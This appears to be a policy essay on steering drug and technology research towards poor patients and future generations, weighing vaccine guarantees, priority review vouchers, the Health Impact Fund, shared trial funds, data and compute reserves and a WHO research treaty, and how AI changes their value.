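Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who don't yet exist. A tuberculosis patient in Nigeria has a little money and may have a vote, but somebody who will be born in 2120 can't spend, vote, lobby, apply for a grant or join a patient committee now. Their influence on research depends entirely on how much people alive today care about them.

Economists express this concern as a discount rate, the percentage by which well-being counts less for each year it lies in the future. Acemoglu and colleagues compared a rate of 0.1% a year, used by the economist Nicholas Stern, with 1.5%, used by William Nordhaus. Well-being a century from now counts about 90% as much as well-being today at the lower rate, and about 23% as much at the higher one. With ε = 3, the lower rate makes it best to move all research to clean technology at once, and the higher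 rate makes it best to wait about 50 years. If clean and dirty energy are very close substitutes (ε = 10), moving at once is best at both rates.

Investors discount the future much more heavily. At an interest rate of 5%, a benefit worth $1 billion in a century is worth about $7.6 million today, and a company whose patent expires after 20 years will collect little of it anyway.

Some technologies, including new weapons and engineered viruses, could do harm on a much larger scale. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many countries had them. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments, foundations and companies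 in *Differential technology development* (2022). They think it is particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI, and cite the precedent of clean energy, which governments have deliberately advanced as a safer substitute for fossil fuels.

The key factor in the proposal is the relative timing of technologies. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years, the protection against it will arrive in 15, and each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of disaster.

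| | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Chance of disaster before protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Year 10 | Year 15 | 9.6% |
| AI halves both times | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 4.9% |
| AI speeds up the danger much more | Year 5 | Year 13 | 14.9% |
| As above, but funders bring protection forward | Year 5 | Year 7 | 4.0% |

AI that speeds up everything equally makes this imaginary world safer, though it leaves people less time to prepare. Uneven acceleration is the problem, and it is plausible in biology because vaccines, unlike weapons, need slow clinical trials. A funder who wanted to apply the principle to AI-driven research could therefore pay for trial sites and vaccine factories in advance, as well as for vaccine design.

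Some organisations already apply parts of the principle. Google DeepMind left viral proteins out of its database, and Anthropic screens credit applications for biosecurity risks. Part of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is for biosecurity and AI safety, and Open Philanthropy has long funded work on both. Private donors with ties to the technology industry therefore have a lot of influence over which dangers researchers prepare for.

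### Can anyone tell protection from danger?

The main objection to differential technological development is that nobody can reliably sort research into protective and dangerous kinds in advance. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early version of the strategy among the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught cities to withstand a siege. Yet strong walls could also protect an aggressive ruler's capital while his army was away. Modern biology has the same difficulty, since a study of how a virus escapes the immune system could help someone design a vaccine or a worse virus. A protective technology may also depend on a dangerous one, in which case slowing work on the dangerous one delays the protection too.

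Sandbrink and colleagues reply that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing. Some cases are fairly clear. Better hospital air filters, for example, are hard to use as a weapon. In less clear cases, how accurate a funder's judgment must be depends on where the money would otherwise go. Suppose a protective project does one unit of good and a dangerous one does ten units of harm. A funder who pays for extra projects that look protective does good on average only if more than about 91% of them really are. But if the money would otherwise go to projects of which half are dangerous, a funder who chooses correctly 60% of the time still reduces the harm. The objection is therefore stronger against new spending than against redirecting research that would happen anyway.

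Caution also disadvantages patients alive today, because withholding viral proteins makes research slightly harder on diseases such as rabies and dengue, which mostly harm poor people.

### How the groups differ

Research neglects some people for reasons besides poverty. African maize growers have too little money to attract much research, and their pests differ from those of the farmers who do attract it. People harmed by climate change include many who are well off, but they are not party to the petrol sales that contribute to the harm. Future people may be richer than we are. If incomes grow by 2% a year, they will be about seven times higher in a century. Research could still neglect dangers to future people because they cannot pay for protection today.

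As with medicines, cheaper research would mainly help people who can pay something, such as farmers who buy seed. Protecting future generations depends on governments, donors and the safety people want to buy for themselves. Pandemic protection has an advantage in attracting funding because people alive now want it too.

A temporary subsidy suits clean energy because drivers and power companies can pay for the technology once it is good enough. People with sleeping sickness would still have almost no money to buy even an excellent drug after a subsidy ended. Past research also seems to influence new research less in medicine, where Acemoglu's estimates of path dependence are close to zero, than it did for cars. Support for neglected diseases would therefore probably have to last until patients became richer or somebody agreed to buy the drugs for them.

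## Ways to shift research priorities

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets set criteria once it exists. The money would help buy a vaccine against pneumococcus for children whose families could not afford it. The bacterium causes pneumonia and meningitis, and was then killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. Italy pledged the most, $635 million, and the Gates Foundation pledged $50 million.

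The donors wanted to reduce a risk that keeps companies out of poor countries. Once a company has built a factory for a vaccine that mainly aid agencies and poor governments will buy, those buyers can bargain the price down close to the cost of making each dose, because the company has already paid for the factory. A company that expects this builds a small factory or none. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) call this the hold-up problem in *Advance Market Commitments* and argue that donors can solve it by promising a price before the company invests. All three economists helped to design the pneumococcal scheme, so they are partly judging their own work.

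### How the vaccine guarantee worked

Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, offered companies ten-year contracts to supply doses at no more than $3.50 each. Each company also received a share of a $1.5 billion fund, in proportion to how much of Gavi's target of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply. A company that promised 50 million doses a year earned a quarter of the fund, or $375 million, which Gavi paid as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of its doses. Over the contract's 500 million doses, this added 75 cents a dose, for an average price of $4.25.

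Gavi tied the money to promised capacity because a simple subsidy on each dose would let a single supplier with a small factory collect the whole fund, though more slowly.

GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. By 2018, nearly half of the children in those countries were getting all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine immunised more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives.

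Gavi would probably have bought some of the vaccine without the scheme, so not all of those effects can be credited to the guarantee. To estimate what the guarantee added, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought in the same period without one. Pneumococcal vaccination in Gavi's countries caught up with worldwide coverage almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccination did. Had it spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it and the world would have lost over 12 million more DALYs. The $1.5 billion, plus about $700 million for the extra doses at $3.50 each, works out at roughly $180 per DALY averted, which is very cheap.

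One comparison vaccine is weak evidence, though, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the guarantee. Gavi's final evaluation used three other vaccines for comparison and concluded that the scheme probably raised coverage. It added that demand might have been high anyway, because pneumococcus does so much harm.

### Did the money pay for research or for supply?

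The Advance Market Commitment (AMC), a fund meant to encourage research, targeted pneumococcal disease. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and by 2007 companies were already running late-stage trials of versions that covered the strains common in poor countries. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the fund chose the wrong disease, since poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the money. Gavi's evaluators found no evidence that the scheme sped up research on new vaccines, although companies did develop multi-dose vials, which cut the cost of each dose.

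The critics are right about research. The record on supply is better but mixed. MSF points to shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children without access to it. Kremer and colleagues reply that shortages of the rotavirus vaccine were worse.

The sharpest disagreement is about price. MSF thinks donors overpaid because they knew too little about the companies' costs, and it notes that the price fell only about 15% in a decade. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken less. But they calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if the lower offer carried only a 4% risk of refusal, because a refusal would leave children unvaccinated, which is worse than wasting some money. That argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost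 any price for a cheap, life-saving product, so donors also need a way to find out what companies would accept.

The only new vaccine to arrive during the scheme came from the Serum Institute of India, which in 2020 agreed to supply it at $2 a dose. PATH, which helped to develop it, reports that the designers chose the ten strains most likely to cause severe disease in Africa, Asia and Latin America, a choice that also kept manufacturing costs down. The vaccine's development received substantial push funding, so it is hard to say how much the guarantee contributed. The Serum Institute received $75 million from the fund. The institute's executive director had predicted that big drug companies would get most of the money and leave little, if anything, for it.

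The pneumococcal scheme is therefore good evidence that a guarantee can increase the supply of a vaccine that is nearly ready, but it provides very little evidence about whether one can persuade a company to start research on a neglected disease. Kremer and another economist, Rachel Glennerster, originally proposed guarantees in 2004 to encourage such early research, with malaria as an example. Kremer and colleagues give a political reason why donors chose an easier target. Companies with a product close to market have more reason to lobby, and politicians don't want to spend effort on a success that will come after they have left office.

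### A guarantee for disease B

A guarantee for disease B has to cover the gap between its drug's expected sales of $400 million and the cost of developing it. Based on the costs worked out earlier, that gap is $600 million without AI, $330 million if AI cuts pre-trial costs by 90%, and $100 million if trials succeed twice as often. If both happened, companies would need no guarantee.

Donors would have to promise more than these sums, because companies spend the money years before they are paid. If investors want 10% a year and the payment arrives eight years after they spend the money, a guarantee worth $600 million to them must pay out about $1,290 million. If AI cuts pre-trial costs by 90% and brings the payment forward by two years, the $330 million becomes about $585 million. AI could thus more than halve the amount donors must promise.

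A small guarantee can also matter when trials are scarce. In the earlier case with only eight trial places, the drug for disease B lost the last place to a drug for disease A that would earn about $12 million more. A promise of slightly more than that sum for the disease B drug would have reversed the choice.

Donors must set the sum before they know how far costs will fall. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be $1,000 million or $730 million. An offer of $600 million always produces the drug. An offer of $330 million produces it half the time, for an average payment of $165 million. The larger offer therefore costs $435 million more on average and raises the chance of getting the drug from 50% to 100%, which works out to $870 million per additional drug. If donors value averting a DALY at $100, the larger offer is worthwhile only when the drug would avert at least 8.7 million DALYs. Donors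 could instead start low and raise the offer every year until a company takes it, but companies might wait for a better price unless they fear a rival will move first.

Guarantees suit diseases whose patients or governments can pay something for a drug. A sleeping sickness drug earns nothing, so the guarantee would have to cover the entire cost, and a donor might as well pay for the research directly.

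Designers of a guarantee for a distant target also have to describe a product that doesn't exist yet. A company could meet every technical requirement with a medicine that patients dislike or clinics can't use. Kremer and colleagues suggest requiring countries to pay part of the price to test whether they want the product, although a payment set too high will exclude the poorest countries.

### Priority review vouchers

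The United States rewards research on neglected diseases without needing a budget for it. Since 2007, a company that wins FDA approval for a drug or vaccine against a listed tropical disease has received a priority review voucher. When the voucher is used, the FDA must aim for a decision on another product within six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher for a product that would earn far more, or sell it.

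Congress extended priority review vouchers to rare childhood diseases in 2012. That programme lapsed and returned in February 2026, with funding until September 2029, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*. The voucher programme for tropical diseases has no expiry date. Vouchers sold for about $100 million until fears that the childhood programme would end made them scarcer. In 2026 they sold for between $180 million and $205 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* and an announcement by Egetis Therapeutics, which sold one for $190 million.

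A voucher worth $180 million would raise the return on disease B's drug to $580 million. That would cover the drug's cost at $500 million but not at $730 million or $1,000 million, so vouchers help disease B only if trials also become more successful. For an average drug against infections, which costs $379 million, a voucher roughly halves the sales a company needs.

For *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), who worked at the FDA, counted commercial projects in a drug-industry database. For tropical diseases with more than 10 million cases a year, the number of projects started each year rose from 21 before the programme to 53 after it began. For rarer tropical diseases it rose from 2 to 12. But research on other infectious diseases rose at about the same time, and 85% of the projects begun since 2007 had failed or not yet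 reached human trials. The estimated effect was clearest for the rarer tropical diseases and only marginal for malaria and tuberculosis. GAO's *Drug Development* (2020), an audit for Congress, reports that some studies found little or no effect. All seven developers the auditors interviewed called vouchers a factor in their decisions, but developers benefit from vouchers and so have an obvious reason to say this.

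*Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) examined all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded up to 2024 and found that about half went to medicines that doctors in affected countries were already using, some of them for decades. One was benznidazole, which Roche launched in 1971 for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in Latin America, and which the FDA approved in 2017. Another was miltefosine, a leishmaniasis drug that India had approved in 2002. Knight Therapeutics acquired it, submitted existing studies to the FDA, and sold the resulting voucher for $125 million. Shortages of the drug continued, and a course costs about $48,000 at American wholesale prices and $1.33 in Pakistan.

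Some drugs that earned priority review vouchers were new, including bedaquiline, which was approved in 2012 for drug-resistant tuberculosis. About 800,000 courses have since been supplied. It is unclear whether its maker, Johnson & Johnson, would have developed it without a voucher, and non-profit and public money also supported the work.

A priority review voucher is worth the same whether a company earns it for a tropical disease or a rare childhood one, but the rare-disease drug can also sell at a high price in rich countries. The FDA has awarded 63 vouchers for rare childhood diseases since 2012, more than four times as many as it has awarded for tropical diseases over a longer period. Vouchers do much more to encourage drugs for rare diseases than for diseases that mainly affect poor people.

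Goh and colleagues want Congress to repeal the tropical programme, or at least to exclude medicines long used abroad and require voucher winners to register their products in affected countries at affordable prices. Another critic, quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, says the faster reviews go to "run-of-the-mill drugs" and waste the FDA's effort. The FDA called for an end to the vouchers in 2016, but in April 2026 it asked Congress to make the childhood programme permanent. Rare-disease patient groups strongly support the vouchers.

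AI could make vouchers less valuable. A buyer pays for a four-month head start, so if AI helped the agency finish ordinary reviews in seven months instead of ten, the advantage would shrink to one month and the price would fall. If AI also helped companies win many more vouchers, the supply would grow, but the number of best-selling drugs worth using them on might not.

Governments can also favour their own aims by offering faster drug reviews. The FDA issued 22 vouchers for drugs that matched five national priorities. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the agency has awarded none since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May 2026, though the health department says the pilot continues.

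### Paying for health gained

The Health Impact Fund, which the philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis proposed in 2008, would pay drug companies for the health gains from their medicines instead of having them profit from the price. A company could register a new medicine with the fund and agree to sell it everywhere at about the cost of making it. Each year for ten years, the fund would pay the company a share of a pool of perhaps $6 billion, equal to its medicine's share of the health gains from all registered medicines. Companies would keep their patents, and registration would be optional.

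Suppose registered medicines together save 60 million DALYs a year, so the fund pays $100 per DALY. A drug for disease B that saves 1 million DALYs a year would earn $1,000 million over ten years, enough to cover its cost even without AI. A drug for disease A that saves as many would earn the same from the fund but $5,000 million on the market, so its maker would not register it. The fund would attract medicines that do a lot of good for people with little money, without donors having to name a disease or describe a product in advance.

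The payment would also adjust when research gets cheaper. If AI helped companies double the health gained from registered medicines, the rate would fall to $50 and disease B's drug would earn $500 million. That would more than cover the drug's cost if it took $365 million to develop, but not if it took $730 million. Donors would not overpay, as they might with a fixed guarantee, but each company would have to guess how many others would join.

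The fund's weak point is measuring the health gained. A malaria drug may save fewer people where clinics run out of stock, and many of the countries where the drug matters most keep poor records. Companies would have to trust the fund's assessors with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Some campaigners for open licensing object that the fund would leave patents in place. Governments have never financed it, so the cases for and against it rest on argument and calculation rather than results.

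### Grants and a shared fund for trials

A developer funded by grants doesn't need sales, but the funder loses the money if the drug fails. Funders also know less than developers about which candidates are promising. This is the usual argument for pull incentives. It is weaker for the non-profit partnerships that develop most medicines for neglected diseases, because they have no shareholders who gain from overselling a weak candidate. They still have staff to pay, though, so they have some incentive to oversell.

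Their record is much better than that of vouchers. DNDi's *Briefing note for the 158th Session of the WHO Executive Board* (2026) reports 13 treatments for six diseases since the organisation's creation in 2003 and 79 products from all such partnerships since 2010. Grants may also be cheaper than guarantees. A simple new drug costs $131 million according to the figures behind the earlier table of non-profit costs, while a company would need a $600 million guarantee for disease B without AI. The two sums omit different things, including the early design of the molecule and help that companies give for free, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

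These partnerships lose funding because donors have other priorities, though few people oppose them in principle. Zimmerman and colleagues propose a fund through which governments and charities would jointly pay for late-stage trials. They interviewed 192 officials, company staff and researchers, then simulated three versions of the fund.

| | Vaccines for 4 diseases | All products for 9 diseases | All products for 30 diseases |
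|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 trial costs | $2.8bn | $9.0bn | $16.8bn |
| Expected new products | 10 | 99 | 147 |
| Deaths prevented by 2035 | 18.4 million | 22.9 million | 26.9 million |
| Cost per DALY saved, including buying vaccines | $84 | $75 | $114 |

All three look like excellent value, but the estimates are optimistic. In the simulation, new vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria all arrive in 2026, but HIV vaccines have failed in late-stage trials and M72, the leading tuberculosis candidate, is still in its final trial. The estimates also assume that a new treatment reaches another tenth of patients every year. When Zimmerman and colleagues doubled the cost of Phase 3 trials and the length of every phase, DALYs saved fell by 70–80%, and the two broader versions no longer saved enough in treatment costs to cover the spending on them.

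A shared fund would not help diseases with no candidates to test. Neglected tropical diseases other than HIV and Chagas disease supplied only about a ninth of the early candidates in the broadest version. AI could change that by producing more candidates, which would also make the fund more useful, because it could compare them all and pay for the best. Nobody has set one up, although WHO published a proposal for a similar fund in 2016. The main obstacle is probably that governments and foundations would have to let a common committee choose projects for them.

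### Data and compute

DNDi asks governments to pay for data on neglected diseases because a shortage of data limits AI tools there. The first version of the two-disease example, which ignored fixed costs, can be used to estimate the value of such data. In that version, companies spent $16 million on disease B and could expect 0.08 successful drugs. If better data made research on the disease 50% more productive, they would spend $36 million and could expect 0.18. A guarantee that added $500 million to the earnings of each successful drug would also raise the expected number to 0.18, and donors could expect to pay about $90 million for it (0.18 × $500 million). Such a dataset would therefore be the better buy if it cost less than $90 million.

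This example overstates the value of data because it leaves out trials, which data do little to shorten. But it shows why the two measures can substitute for each other. AI also raises the value of data, because a model can reuse the same measurements for many projects, including those of laboratories that could never have collected them. The malaria screening results behind dd4gh and the free release of AlphaFold's predictions are small successful examples. Each experimentally determined protein structure costs $100,000 or more, so $50 million would buy at most 500 structures from neglected parasites.

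The people who hold useful data have reasons not to share them. Companies guard records of failed compounds because the records might help a rival, and patients may not have agreed to let strangers use their health records. DNDi supports laws on ownership and consent, but also asks governments to limit the cost and delay of sharing data.

Governments could also reserve part of the compute in their AI programmes for problems with little commercial value. A researcher who now has to persuade a programme that sleeping sickness fits its priorities would instead apply to a pool meant for such diseases. The reserve need not be large. Setting aside 5% of the $150 million that Anthropic has committed to the Genesis Mission would give the US Energy Department $7.5 million, equal to 150 of Anthropic's largest rare-disease grants.

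This policy has not been tested. Teams working on fusion or weapons would object to losing capacity, and some of the reserved compute might sit idle, since laboratories that lack data and staff can't use much computing. Releasing unused capacity to other projects each month would deal with the idle compute. The measure would work best alongside new data.

### Conditions on public money and AI credits

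Funders can set conditions on how the results of their projects are used. DNDi wants governments to require that the projects they fund share their data and methods, license their results to more than one company, and make the products affordable. It cites the covid-19 pandemic, when governments spent heavily on vaccines but failed to secure fair access to them.

Cyprium Therapeutics developed a treatment for Menkes disease, a rare and usually fatal childhood illness, with help from an NIH institute. When the company sold the resulting priority review voucher for $205 million in February 2026, a binding term required it to give the institute 20% of the proceeds, according to RARE Daily's *Cyprium to Sell PRV for $205 Million* (2026). The institute can put that $41 million towards other research on children's health.

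Conditions attached to funding also cost companies money. If a guarantee of $600 million only just makes disease B's drug worthwhile, a condition that costs the company $40 million will stop the project. The same condition would make almost no difference to a drug for disease A, which earns $5,000 million. A requirement to sell cheaply in poor countries costs little when the company expected few sales there. Companies resist it mainly out of a fear, noted by Kremer and colleagues, that richer countries will see the low price and demand it too.

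AI companies could attach similar terms to credits, and Anthropic already requires open publication from scientists in the basic-research track of its rare-disease grants. A company could also ask recipients to license any resulting medicine cheaply for poor countries. But grants of at most $50,000 give it little leverage, and a start-up would turn the credits down rather than give up control of a drug worth hundreds of millions. Governments have much more leverage over AI companies. When an agency supplies data or computing to build a scientific model, it could require free access to the model for work on neglected diseases. DNDi asks for roughly this when it says that publicly funded models should stay open to public benefit.

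### Coordination through WHO or a treaty

A government that pays for malaria research bears the full cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so it has a reason to let others pay. An agreement can change this by making contributions depend on one another. If Britain gives $1 on condition that other countries add $4, its $1 buys $5 of research.

In 2012 an expert group convened by WHO recommended a binding convention requiring each country to spend at least 0.01% of national income on research into the health needs of developing countries. To meet that target, the United States would have to spend about 40% more on neglected diseases than it did in 2023, and Britain and India around four times as much as they did. If every country complied, governments would spend roughly $10 billion a year, compared with $2.6 billion now. Rich countries, which would have paid most of the money,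 resisted a binding commitment, and WHO's members agreed only to a few demonstration projects.

DNDi reports that Article 9.5 of the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in 2025, commits countries to develop policies on public-interest conditions for research they fund. Each government decides what those policies contain, and the agreement binds only countries that ratify it. The United States, by far the largest public funder of this research, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO.

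WHO can also influence research without a treaty by saying what is needed. It has been preparing a research plan for neglected tropical diseases that would rank the gaps. It first planned to publish the plan in 2025 but had not done so by January 2026. The ranking would not come with funding, but it could become more useful as AI produces more candidates than anyone can test, because it would help funders who want to choose by need.

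### Which barrier each measure removes

| Measure | Tried or proposed | Low sales | Missing data | Costly trials | National priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | Tried, for a vaccine close to market | Yes | No | Repays them after success | No |
| Priority review voucher | In use since 2007 | By up to about $200m | No | No | No |
| Health Impact Fund | Proposed | Yes | No | Repays them after success | Partly |
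| Product development partnerships | In use | Yes, they need no profit | Partly | When grants are large enough | No |
| Shared fund for trials | Proposed | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Paying for data | Tried on a small scale | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reserved public compute | Proposed | No | No | No | Within one country's programme |
| Access terms | Tried in places | No | When they require sharing | No | Partly |
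| Research treaty | Proposed, and resisted in 2012 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The measures that have worked best so far, partnerships and the vaccine guarantee, depended on donors who already cared about poor patients. None of the measures in the table creates that concern. A treaty comes closest to making governments act without it, but governments have resisted a treaty more firmly than any other measure.

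The best way to shift research priorities changes as research gets cheaper. When finding a drug molecule was slow and expensive, donors could do a lot of good by funding discovery. If AI takes over much of that work, an extra dollar will probably do more good funding data that the models lack and trials that they can't replace.
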